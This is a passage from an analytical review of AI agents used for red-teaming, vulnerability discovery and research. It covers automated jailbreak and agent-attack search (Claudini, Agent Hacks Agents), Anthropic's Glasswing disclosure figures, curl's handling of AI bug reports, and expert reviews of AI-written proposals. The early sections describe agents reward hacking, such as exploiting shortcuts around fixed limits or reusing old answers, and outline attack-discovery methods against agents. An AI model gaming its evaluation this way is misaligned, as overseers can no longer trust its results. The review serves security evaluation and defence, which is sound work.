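Whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on what the experiment is meant to test. A real attacker would gladly reuse an old answer, but the researchers wanted to know whether the search method had improved, and a method that starts from a nearly finished answer can't show this.

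The revised paper also reports a shortcut found by GPT-5.5, so the problem isn't confined to one company's model. Under the published instructions, a method must not change the size limit, the computing budget or other fixed settings. An instruction is a weak safeguard when an agent can write any program, so it is safer for the harness to enforce the limits itself, as in Karpathy's project, where the agent may not edit the file that computes the score. That wouldn't stop an agent from storing an old answer inside a new method, so someone still has to read the winning program.

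Information also leaked between two of the runs. The published instructions point the agent to a results folder that all runs share, and to methods that came out of other runs. Sharing makes sense if the aim is to find the strongest attack, but it undermines a comparison between two agents, because the second may have read the first one's answer. *Claudini* describes the Claude and Kimi runs that produced the same algorithm as independent, but their agreement is less informative if one run had access to the other's results. Giving each agent a fresh copy of the library, without results from other runs, would make the comparison much easier to trust.

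People also influenced the results more than the word "autonomous" might suggest. The design lets a person step in when the agent gets stuck or starts reward hacking. According to the first version, the researchers moved the agent on to a different model whenever its progress stalled in the run on random targets. This supervision was reasonable, but the people who decided when to intervene deserve part of the credit for the final methods.

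### Fixing the hypothesis before the test

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Hacks Agents* that a high success rate doesn't explain why an attack works. They object that earlier systems, including Claudini, keep the attacks that worked but not the conditions that made them work. If an old attack fails on a new version of a model, a tester can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack was a poor match for the new version.

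Their own system looks for weaknesses in AI agents that edit files and run commands. It stores explanations, which they call "vulnerability concepts". Each one describes how a failure happens, what condition makes it possible, and what observation would disprove the explanation. For instance, a concept might be that an agent skips a certain check in a certain situation. If the agent makes the check in that situation, the explanation is wrong.

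A lead agent chooses a test case. A second agent writes down a hypothesis about the case before a third agent designs an attack to test it, so the agents can't invent an explanation later to fit the result. The system runs the attack in a fresh, isolated copy of the target, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether it caused harm. A fourth agent compares the full record of the run with the hypothesis and marks it as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

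The system keeps a concept for later use if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from an attack that succeeded, and a high enough smoothed rate:

smoothed rate = (confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

The smoothing acts as if there had been one extra confirmation and one extra failure, so a short lucky streak counts for less. The rule works out as follows:

| Confirmations | Conclusive tests | Smoothed rate | Kept? |
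|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | No, too few confirmations |
| 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 5/8 = 0.63 | Yes |

The system checks the rule after each conclusive test, so a concept can fail after five tests and pass after the sixth, as the last two rows show. This makes the rule fairly lenient. If tests are independent, an explanation that holds only half the time still has a 41% chance of passing within its first six conclusive tests.

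The agents that propose the hypotheses, design the attacks and judge the explanations all run on the same model, so they can share a misunderstanding that the judging doesn't catch. The validation step in the false-alarm example has the same weakness. The benchmark's judge independently confirms that an attack succeeded, but not that the explanation is correct.

Mao and colleagues ended up with 117 concepts, which together had 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications. About 87% of the conclusive tests on these concepts were confirmations, partly because the rule discards concepts with many failures.

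### How much better were the concepts?

The researchers tested the concepts on held-out cases from three benchmarks, allowing one attack per case with no retries. The concepts succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival systems. The success rate was about 76% on AgentHazard, 42% on DTap and 23% on AgentDyn, so a different choice of benchmarks would have produced a different average.

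The paper calls its targets production agents because they ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used commercial harnesses, but the models inside were MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results therefore don't show how often the same attacks would work on Claude Code with a Claude model or on Codex with an OpenAI model.

Mao and colleagues also replayed the benchmarks' published attacks, which anyone could download, with no search at all. The figures in their main table imply an average success rate of about 37% for these attacks. That is higher than any of the five rivals, although three of the rivals made more than 2,000 discovery attempts in Claude Code alone. The concepts' average lead over the best alternative is therefore about ten points. On DTap, the published attacks did slightly better than the concepts in both harnesses.

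Much of the advantage on one benchmark also came from a better model. The research agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rivals generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. For a fairer comparison, the researchers repeated their experiment with Qwen-3.7-Max against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark | Concepts, Opus 4.8 | Concepts, Qwen | Best rival on Qwen |
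|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 85.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| AgentDyn | 37.5% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| DTap | 59.2% | 53.1% | 52.0% |

When both sides use the same model, the lead disappears on AgentHazard and is only one case out of 98 on DTap. A clear lead remains on AgentDyn, though that benchmark has only 56 held-out cases. The comparison leaves out one rival, AutoRISE, because its research agent runs on the host harness's model. AutoRISE had scored 56.1% on DTap, more than the concepts scored with Qwen. The method seems to help on some tasks, but the full 14-point gap doesn't measure how much it helps.

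Efficiency is a better argument for the method. The system made fewer attack attempts during discovery than any rival in either harness, with 594 in Claude Code and 634 in Codex. These totals exclude the research agents' model calls for planning attacks and judging results, so the whole process may not have used less compute.

The concepts also worked beyond the cases that produced them. On AgentHazard, concepts found on one model and used on another had, on average, 88% of the success rate of concepts found on the target model itself. Moving them between Claude Code and Codex lowered their success rate by six to nine points. They transferred less reliably to different kinds of task, and concepts from DTap succeeded in only 7.7% of AgentDyn cases. Some of these failures are expected, because an explanation that applies only under stated conditions should fail where those conditions are absent.

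### Which safeguards improved the research

To see which parts of the process mattered, Mao and colleagues removed them one at a time. The averages below cover all three benchmarks and both harnesses:

| Part removed | Average fall in held-out success |
|---|---|
| The statement of what would prove the hypothesis wrong | 13.4 points |
| The critic | 5.8 points |
| The memory, including the need for repeated confirmation | 3.9 points |

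Stating what would refute a hypothesis made the largest difference, and removing this step reduced success on every benchmark in both harnesses. This supports the general idea of making an agent commit in advance. However, the experiment kept the rule that the hypothesis comes before the attack, so it doesn't show how much the order alone contributes. A direct test would have one group of agents write the same kind of explanation after seeing the result.

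The critic is a separate agent that reviews the work every ten rounds, with no memory of earlier discussions. It looks for reward hacking, weak hypotheses, areas the search has neglected, and concepts that could be combined. In one setting, removing it lowered the success rate during discovery only from 74.00% to 72.46% but lowered held-out success by 17.78 points, so measuring only discovery success would have missed most of its benefit.

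That setting used one model in one harness, with 90 held-out cases, so the fall of 17.78 points amounts to 16 cases. The critic's average effect was about a third as large, and it had no effect in Codex on AgentDyn. The 17.78-point fall is therefore a poor estimate of a critic's usual effect, though it is still a useful warning about discovery scores.

Requiring repeated confirmation had the smallest average effect on success. Its main benefit was a wider range of effective concepts. Without it, the number of effective concepts fell in 12 of the 18 settings, even where the success rate hardly changed. Finding several different weaknesses is more useful for repairing an agent than finding one that works very often.

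### From an explanation to a repair

A patch can also test whether a particular condition makes an attack possible, because removing that condition should then stop the attack. Mao and colleagues sorted their concepts into eight families, seven of which occurred on AgentHazard. They wrote a patch for each of the seven, using only evidence from discovery. One patch, for example, checks the user's authority before the agent takes a privileged action. The patches cut attack success in all seven families, by 36 points on average.

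Together, the patches reduced the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41.11 percentage points, from about 76% to 35%. The strongest of three general defences, a model that screens incoming messages, reduced it to about 49%. Most of this improvement probably comes from acting on the right conditions, since the general defences were tested against the same attacks and could have blocked them.

The patches are a partial repair, since about a third of the attacks still worked. The researchers also replayed existing attacks against the patched agents without adapting them, whereas an attacker who knew about a patch would look for a way around it. A defence can also reduce attacks by blocking ordinary work, so a developer would need to measure how many legitimate tasks a patched agent still completes.

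### Should surviving such an agent be the minimum bar?

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attack by an autoresearch agent, and that a defence that doesn't can't credibly be called robust.

Low cost is a good argument for these experiments. Their agents ran on ordinary subscriptions, priced from $20 for the Kimi agent to $200 for Claude Code, and each run used five graphics processors. The processors cost more than the subscriptions, but a research group that develops defences will often have similar equipment. Agents can also adapt to the defence they face, as a determined attacker would, whereas a fixed set of old attacks becomes less informative over time because developers can train against it.

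The standard works well when an agent succeeds. If the agent breaks a defence on held-out cases, and an attacker could have the same access to the model, the defence has a real problem. The access condition matters because the methods in *Claudini* need the model's internals. A developer that releases its model openly can't object to a test that uses them. A company that keeps its model private could reasonably claim that its defence works against outsiders, and an agent like AutoRedTeamer, which sees only the model's replies, would be a fairer test.

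Much less can be concluded when a defence survives, because the result depends on which model the agent used, how many earlier methods it could read, how long it ran and how much computing each attack received. An agent as weak as the one without the library might fail to break even a poor defence. The claim that a defence "survived autoresearch" therefore means little unless the developer reports these conditions. Developers would also have to repeat the test as models improve.

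Autoresearch also shouldn't replace cheaper tests. Tuned versions of older methods beat the agent's methods on Llama-2-7B, and published attacks beat all five rival systems on average in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. A sensible minimum would be to replay known attacks, then try tuned versions of the best earlier methods, and then add an agent that searches for something better. The agent's search is unnecessary if the known attacks already defeat the defence.

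The repairs in *Agent Hacks Agents* would not yet meet the standard proposed in *Claudini*, because they were tested only against a fixed set of attacks. The obvious next test would be to run the discovery loop again on the patched agents.

Independent replication would strengthen the case for using these agents as a standard. Mao and colleagues, a different research group, provide some support because they built on the same kind of loop and found attacks that worked on held-out cases. But they studied different targets and a different kind of attack, so their results can't confirm the size of the gains in *Claudini*. The code and agent-made methods from *Claudini* are public. A convincing replication would test those methods against defences that appeared after their release and compare them with competing methods tuned by people who have no stake in the result.

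## What became of the flaws agents reported in real software

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the software that people use every day. The closest available measure of an agent's report is whether a reviewer can reproduce the flaw and whether the maintainer fixes it. Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed record of these outcomes. The curl project gives a good account of what it is like to receive such reports. Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in billions of phones, cars and servers.

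### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) quoted the totals for 22 May in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The other May figures below come from Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

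| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces as a candidate. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and judged 6,009 valid, which gives the 94.2% true-positive rate at the top of the dashboard. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and patched 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported.

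Between the two dates, Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day and maintainers patched three a day. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates. At the pace since then, getting through the unreported ones alone would take more than four years. Many will never be worth reporting, but the backlog is growing because findings arrive faster than people can handle them.

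In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and maintainers were already overloaded. The age of the reports explains much less now. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

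Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

The patch count is still the best number on the dashboard, because maintainers rarely change code for a flaw that doesn't exist. But Anthropic counts any patch made after its report, and the maintainer may have been responding to someone else's report of the same flaw.

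### What "valid" includes

The valid findings include flaws that somebody had already reported. They also include flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack.

Anthropic counts them because it gets the firms' verdicts before the maintainers say which flaws they intend to fix. It acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes in both directions and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

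The 94.2% rate doesn't cover the 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, that went to maintainers without outside review. In May, Anthropic described these as reports that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. But according to the November dashboard, direct reporting "also happens" when maintainers ask for it, which suggests that requests explain only some of these reports. Anthropic's published policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard unless Anthropic's own staff check most of the direct reports.

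The firms judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 reviewed findings have reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or already have a fix, but Anthropic says many others are real flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. As a result, maintainers have received more unreviewed reports than reviewed ones, even though the reviewed ones would waste less of their time.

### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

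In May, Anthropic projected that its scans would turn out to have found nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity, even if Claude found nothing more. Claude had rated 6,202 findings that serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them, judged 1,587 valid (90.6%), and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). Applying the last percentage to the whole group gives:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,873

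This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Anthropic doesn't say that reviewers chose findings at random. If they did, chance would shift the total by only about 100 either way. If they started with the clearest cases or the most promising projects, the rest would contain fewer serious flaws. If serious flaws were half as common among the rest, for example, the total would be about 2,500.

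Later results somewhat support the assumption. The share of valid findings rose from 90.6% in May to 94.2% in November, after the firms had reviewed several thousand more. If they had started with the easy cases, the rate should have fallen. The comparison is rough, because the May figure covers only findings that Claude rated as serious, while the November figure covers every severity and includes findings from newer models.

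Other later evidence weakens the projection. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the dashboard's totals fell between 2 October and 2 November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's own. The 3,900 may therefore include some flaws twice. It also includes flaws that were already known, because the reviewers counted those as valid.

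The total also depends on who judges which flaws are serious. The projection uses reviewers' ratings, and maintainers appear to rate the flaws' severity considerably lower.

### VulnCheck's objections

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists the individual findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He considers Claude a valuable tool for finding flaws but found three problems with the published record.

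His most important objection is about severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. It says the outside firms do consider this context, so their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's.

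The November dashboard makes it possible to check the last point on 1,868 findings that the firms have rated:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

When the firms disagreed with Claude, they chose a lower rating three times out of four. Claude uses "critical" too freely, since the firms lowered 44% of those ratings, though most dropped only one step, to high. Overall, Claude rated 76.6% of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 75.5% that way. If the firms judge severity as maintainers do, the 40-point gap that Garrity found should appear here too, but the difference is only 1.1 points.

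Part of the reason may be that the table covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it reports them, so a flaw that a firm has downgraded is less likely to enter the ledger. The May figures fit this explanation, since reviewers then confirmed a high or critical rating for only 69% of the valid findings that Claude had rated as serious, compared with 96% in the November table. Claude's ratings may also have improved, but the table probably overstates their accuracy.

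Selection may also exaggerate the gap that Garrity found. If Anthropic mostly reports flaws that Claude rated highly, some of those ratings will be too high by chance, so any second rating will be lower on average (the winner's curse). On the other hand, maintainers usually give a rating by publishing an advisory, and they may be less likely to publish one for a trivial flaw, so they might rate the remaining reports even lower. For a fair comparison, maintainers would rate a random sample of valid findings without seeing Claude's ratings.

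Garrity also criticised the ledger for omitting the details behind each rating under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns facts about a flaw into a standard score. Those details would help explain the disagreements but wouldn't settle them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, announced under the heading "CVSS is dead to us" that he refuses to publish CVSS scores.

Garrity's second objection was that the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202), which made him doubt the true-positive rate, then 91.4%. This argument is weak. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, but also if the flaw was already known or if an edit to the details creates a new entry. Even if all 245 withdrawn findings were false alarms, they would be 9% of the 2,736 entries, about what you would expect at a true-positive rate of 91.4%.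 Few flaws had been fixed mainly because 2,096 others were still waiting for a fix. Garrity is right, though, that outsiders can't check this properly, because the ledger gives no reason for entries withdrawn before publication.

His third objection was that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while the ledger listed only 202. The ledger may have marked a flaw as fixed only once its disclosure window had closed, while the dashboard counted every patch. Anthropic names the affected project only after that window closes, which would explain why Garrity was able to count the projects behind all 202 fixed findings. That difference doesn't explain why one of Anthropic's lists contained 70 CVE numbers and another 82.

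The identifiers are a poor way to count flaws. One advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three of Claude's findings, and one of those findings has two CVE numbers. Because identifiers and flaws don't match one to one, the November dashboard can show 733 identifiers but only 629 patches.

The record has become more complete since September, with the ledger growing from 2,736 entries to 7,349. The ledger now includes CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic publicised in April but Garrity couldn't find there in June. Fewer than half of the 230 CVE records that Anthropic counts are public so far.

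Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells Claude, and a long list of serious flaws makes its model look powerful. The outside firms work on the project at Anthropic's request. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws matter most, and customers may value that data more if they distrust large headline counts. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected to having to trust Anthropic while the details stay secret. Some of this distrust is unavoidable during an embargo, but it should fade as Anthropic publishes more findings.

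### Other companies' records

Other programmes publish less, and their figures cover different stages of the process. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, piloted Microsoft's MDASH system and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports.

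Reviewed reports make up a similar share of Glasswing's candidates, 4.9%, but the similarity means little. Most of Anthropic's candidates haven't been reviewed, so their absence from the reports isn't evidence that they are false. One system may also count rough guesses as findings when another would discard them first. The pilot's average of about 16 reports per project is more informative, because a small team could plausibly read that many.

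MDASH also found 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical, which Microsoft patched in April and May. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft published neither the false-positive rate nor the number of candidates those 16 came from. MDASH can therefore find important flaws in heavily tested software, but it is unclear from these results how much work its other findings caused.

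Organisations that scan their own code have had the best results in getting flaws fixed. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The difference may partly reflect how much effort Mozilla put into each search. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'.

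Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by November. Anthropic says the difference in speed is largely because companies can assign paid staff to fix their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers and have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw. These results all come from Anthropic or its partners, and none includes a count of findings that users rejected.

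### How curl went from too many bad reports to too many good ones

*curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's maintainer, describes several years of worthless AI-written reports, after which the project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. Around March 2026 the reports became good, and the problem became how many there were. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

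A good report takes longer to handle than a bad one. Stenberg's team has to confirm the flaw, judge its importance, write a patch, work out which version introduced the mistake, write a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. He was spending almost all his working days on this and worried about the health of his colleagues. The team was then halfway through its release cycle and had already confirmed 12 flaws for the next release, a record.

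Before Mythos, three AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. At least a dozen or so of their findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. Expectations for Mythos were therefore high when someone with access to the model scanned curl and sent Stenberg the report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about. The report also described about twenty bugs not listed as vulnerabilities, and these descriptions were mostly correct.

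Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. That was reasonable for curl, but a single scan of an exceptionally well-tested program is weak evidence about the model in general. The earlier tools had also removed many of the easier bugs, which makes any later tool look worse. Stenberg acknowledges both points and still thinks AI tools are much better than older code scanners.

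Garrity saw curl's result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, but the two may measure different things. A security firm could count a documented weakness as valid because it is real, even if it is unlikely to be fixed, whereas curl counted it as false.

A larger test in November shows how much the definition matters. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a free service that uses Mythos and other Claude models to send maintainers reports and proposed fixes, as Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, describes. curl enrolled in late October, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. This was the verdict in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

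| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 91% if ordinary bugs count as successes and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The fix recommended in the last row's report would have replaced correct code with code that had the flaw the report described.

The scanner hadn't exaggerated the severity much, rating 44 of the flaws low and one medium. Its main mistake was calling bugs vulnerabilities when they could harm hardly anyone. Stenberg observes that AI models tend to find strange combinations of settings that no real application would use. They can then describe the result as an attack.

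curl's standards had also changed. To cope with the number of reports, the team had started to treat more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. That can't explain the whole result. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's.

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to report a far more serious flaw in the way curl uploads data, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. An attack would need many conditions to be met, so Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely just crash the program. Even so, the curl project gave the flaw its first high rating since 2023 and released the fix two weeks earlier than planned. A team that had stopped reading the scanner's reports because most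 were trivial would have missed this flaw, so a source with low precision can still be useful.

### What helps a maintainer

The September report included a complete environment in which anyone could trigger the flaw, and curl's team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg asks every reporter for a reproducer, a program that triggers the flaw. Without one, the maintainers have to write their own to test their fix. He also asks for a proposed patch, the earliest affected version, and an opening paragraph in which a person explains the problem in a few sentences.

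A reproducer doesn't show whether a bug is a vulnerability. The 45 reports in November had reproducers too, and many had patches. Some of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. When Stenberg wrote about the reports, 11 of the bugs were still open. It might help most if the agent read the project's documentation and explained, in a sentence or two, which real application the flaw would harm.

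Limiting how fast reports arrive also helps. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and its policy is to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg (2026) says may be the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and reviewed neglected contributions, and no emergency forced them to end the break.

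The break didn't reduce the number of flaws, though. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg also belongs to the security teams of other projects that took no break, and reports to those projects hardly slowed. His experience can't show how typical curl is, because curl has paid developers, decades of testing and a lead developer who writes about its problems in public. A survey of smaller projects would be better evidence of how most maintainers are coping.

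### Duplicates

When many people run similar agents on the same code, they find the same flaws. Garrity's June article describes one such flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. AISLE, a company that builds AI security tools, had found it and helped fix it well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 published findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

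In these cases Claude had found a real flaw, but Anthropic's report was still useless to the maintainer. This is more likely when a finding waits months for review, because others have time to report the flaw first. Checking the latest version of the code just before sending a report would catch flaws the project has already fixed, but not those someone else has reported privately, which only the maintainer knows about.

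Duplicates within one programme are easier to prevent. Anthropic could compare new findings with its own records before reporting them, but it sent many reports before discovering that they repeated its other findings. Stenberg advises reporters to expect that a maintainer may already have seen the same flaw reported seven times. Duplicates take time to recognise because two agents can describe the same flaw in different words and trigger it in different ways.

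If two finders discover the same flaw independently, an attacker with a similar agent could probably find it too. Duplicate reports therefore give the maintainer a reason to fix the flaw sooner and to doubt that secrecy will protect it for long.

### The argument over embargoes

An embargo works best when only the finder and the maintainer know about a flaw. Agents make this harder to ensure, because someone else may find the flaw independently, or an agent may work it out from public clues such as a code change. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so projects need to patch and release faster. curl has seen a milder version of this, in which researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes in nearby code whenever the project announces new flaws and fixes.

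On 26 October, curl stopped using embargoes for most flaws. Reporters must now file low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg hopes that more people will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Companies that distribute curl can also see problems earlier. But attackers can read about a flaw weeks before most users have a release that fixes it, and Stenberg admits that this gives them slightly longer to exploit it.

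The policy depends on someone recognising a serious flaw before it becomes public. Stenberg considers the risk small because researchers almost never understate a flaw's severity. That may be less true of agents. In Anthropic's table, Claude had rated 438 findings low or medium, and the outside firms raised 38 of them, almost 9%, to high or critical. The true share is probably lower, because serious flaws are more likely to enter the ledger. Even so, a project that adopts curl's policy shouldn't let an agent's rating decide where a report goes. Reporters who are unsure can still write to curl privately first, which seems safer for anything an agent has rated medium.

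curl's approach to minor flaws is probably right, because secrecy takes up maintainers' time and protects users less than it used to. But for serious flaws, even a few weeks of protection can matter, and curl kept its high-severity flaw private for the month between the report and the release.

Anthropic still relies on embargoes. It generally publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch. Garrity pointed out that Anthropic promises in one passage of its policy to publish as soon as a patch appears, but describes the 45-day wait in another. In June he counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Anthropic then didn't update the ledger until about the end of August, so it can't have published those 168 there on time. The policy allows extensions, and publishing late may protect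 users if no patch exists, but a deadline puts little pressure on a maintainer if the finder regularly lets it pass.

### Missed flaws and prevented attacks

None of these records measures recall, but curl gives some idea of how many flaws an agent can miss. Mythos found only one vulnerability there in May. A community effort then found many more, and the next release fixed 18, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Most of the others were presumably in the code when Mythos scanned it. If all of them were, the scan found about 6% of the flaws confirmed within the next two months, and a smaller share of all the flaws in the code. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

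That figure comes from one scan, which someone else ran with settings Stenberg didn't choose, and a longer search might have found more. A short list of findings therefore shouldn't reassure anyone. The Mythos report stated that problems were unlikely in curl's most heavily tested code, but four months later the OSS Scanner found the high-severity flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a standard protocol for web traffic.

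The number of prevented attacks is even harder to estimate. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity reported that the number of published flaws had risen sharply, while the number that attackers exploit wasn't growing from year to year. He takes this as a sign that fears about AI-discovered flaws are exaggerated. The same numbers would appear if defenders were fixing dangerous flaws just fast enough to keep up with better-equipped attackers, or if most of the new flaws were of no use to attackers.

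To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what attackers would have found without the patches. They could compare similar projects that joined a scanning programme at different times and count later attacks on each. Successful attacks on any single project are rare, so the comparison would need many projects and several years.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. An American power company recently asked Stenberg's team to update an old copy of curl's library that it had found on a Windows computer. The team couldn't help, because many of the thousands of Windows programs that use the library install their own copy, and only a program's maker can safely replace its copy. On Anthropic's dashboard, a flaw in that library would count as patched from the day curl fixed it.

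## Expert reviews and disputed cases of claimed discoveries

Unlike a software flaw, a research idea rarely comes with a test case that demonstrates it, so an expert has to read it and judge whether it is sound and new. The verdict depends heavily on who the expert is and what they are looking for.

### Experts who looked for copies

In 2024, Si and colleagues found that experts considered research proposals written by a language model more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 specialists in language processing to assume that the AI-written documents copied earlier work and to search for the sources.

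The experts judged 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them for the study, using the method of Si and colleagues. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, the 2024 system that wrote whole papers. For the new proposals, each expert chose a familiar topic, received five proposals on it and judged three. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant much of it came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the supposed sources whether they agreed, and adjusted the scores.

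Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check. The published counts imply that the experts had originally flagged 24 documents. The source authors ruled on 18 of those and lowered six below the threshold, but no source authors could be reached for the other six. An expert who expects to find a copy will therefore sometimes see one that isn't there. The source authors aren't neutral either, since they may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's.

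The study also has no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers often borrow from each other, so some of their proposals would probably score 4 too. The 24% figure is therefore a good reason for caution about 2024 systems, but it doesn't show that they copied more than people do.

One of the showcase proposals from Si and colleagues shows how a copy can pass for a new idea. It matched a 2023 paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, with the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. The experts in Si and colleagues' study had missed it, probably because they were asked to rate novelty, not to look for a source.

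Software did no better at finding sources. The proposal-writing system's own check for copying removed only about 1% of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately paraphrased from real papers. Claude detected 89% of the copies when given the original, but only 51% when it had to find the original first. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 they were given.

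### The authors of the real paper as reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra credit for graphics processors, and access to the open web. It couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

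One question was how well developers can control a model's "persona", or personality traits. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was trained on.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
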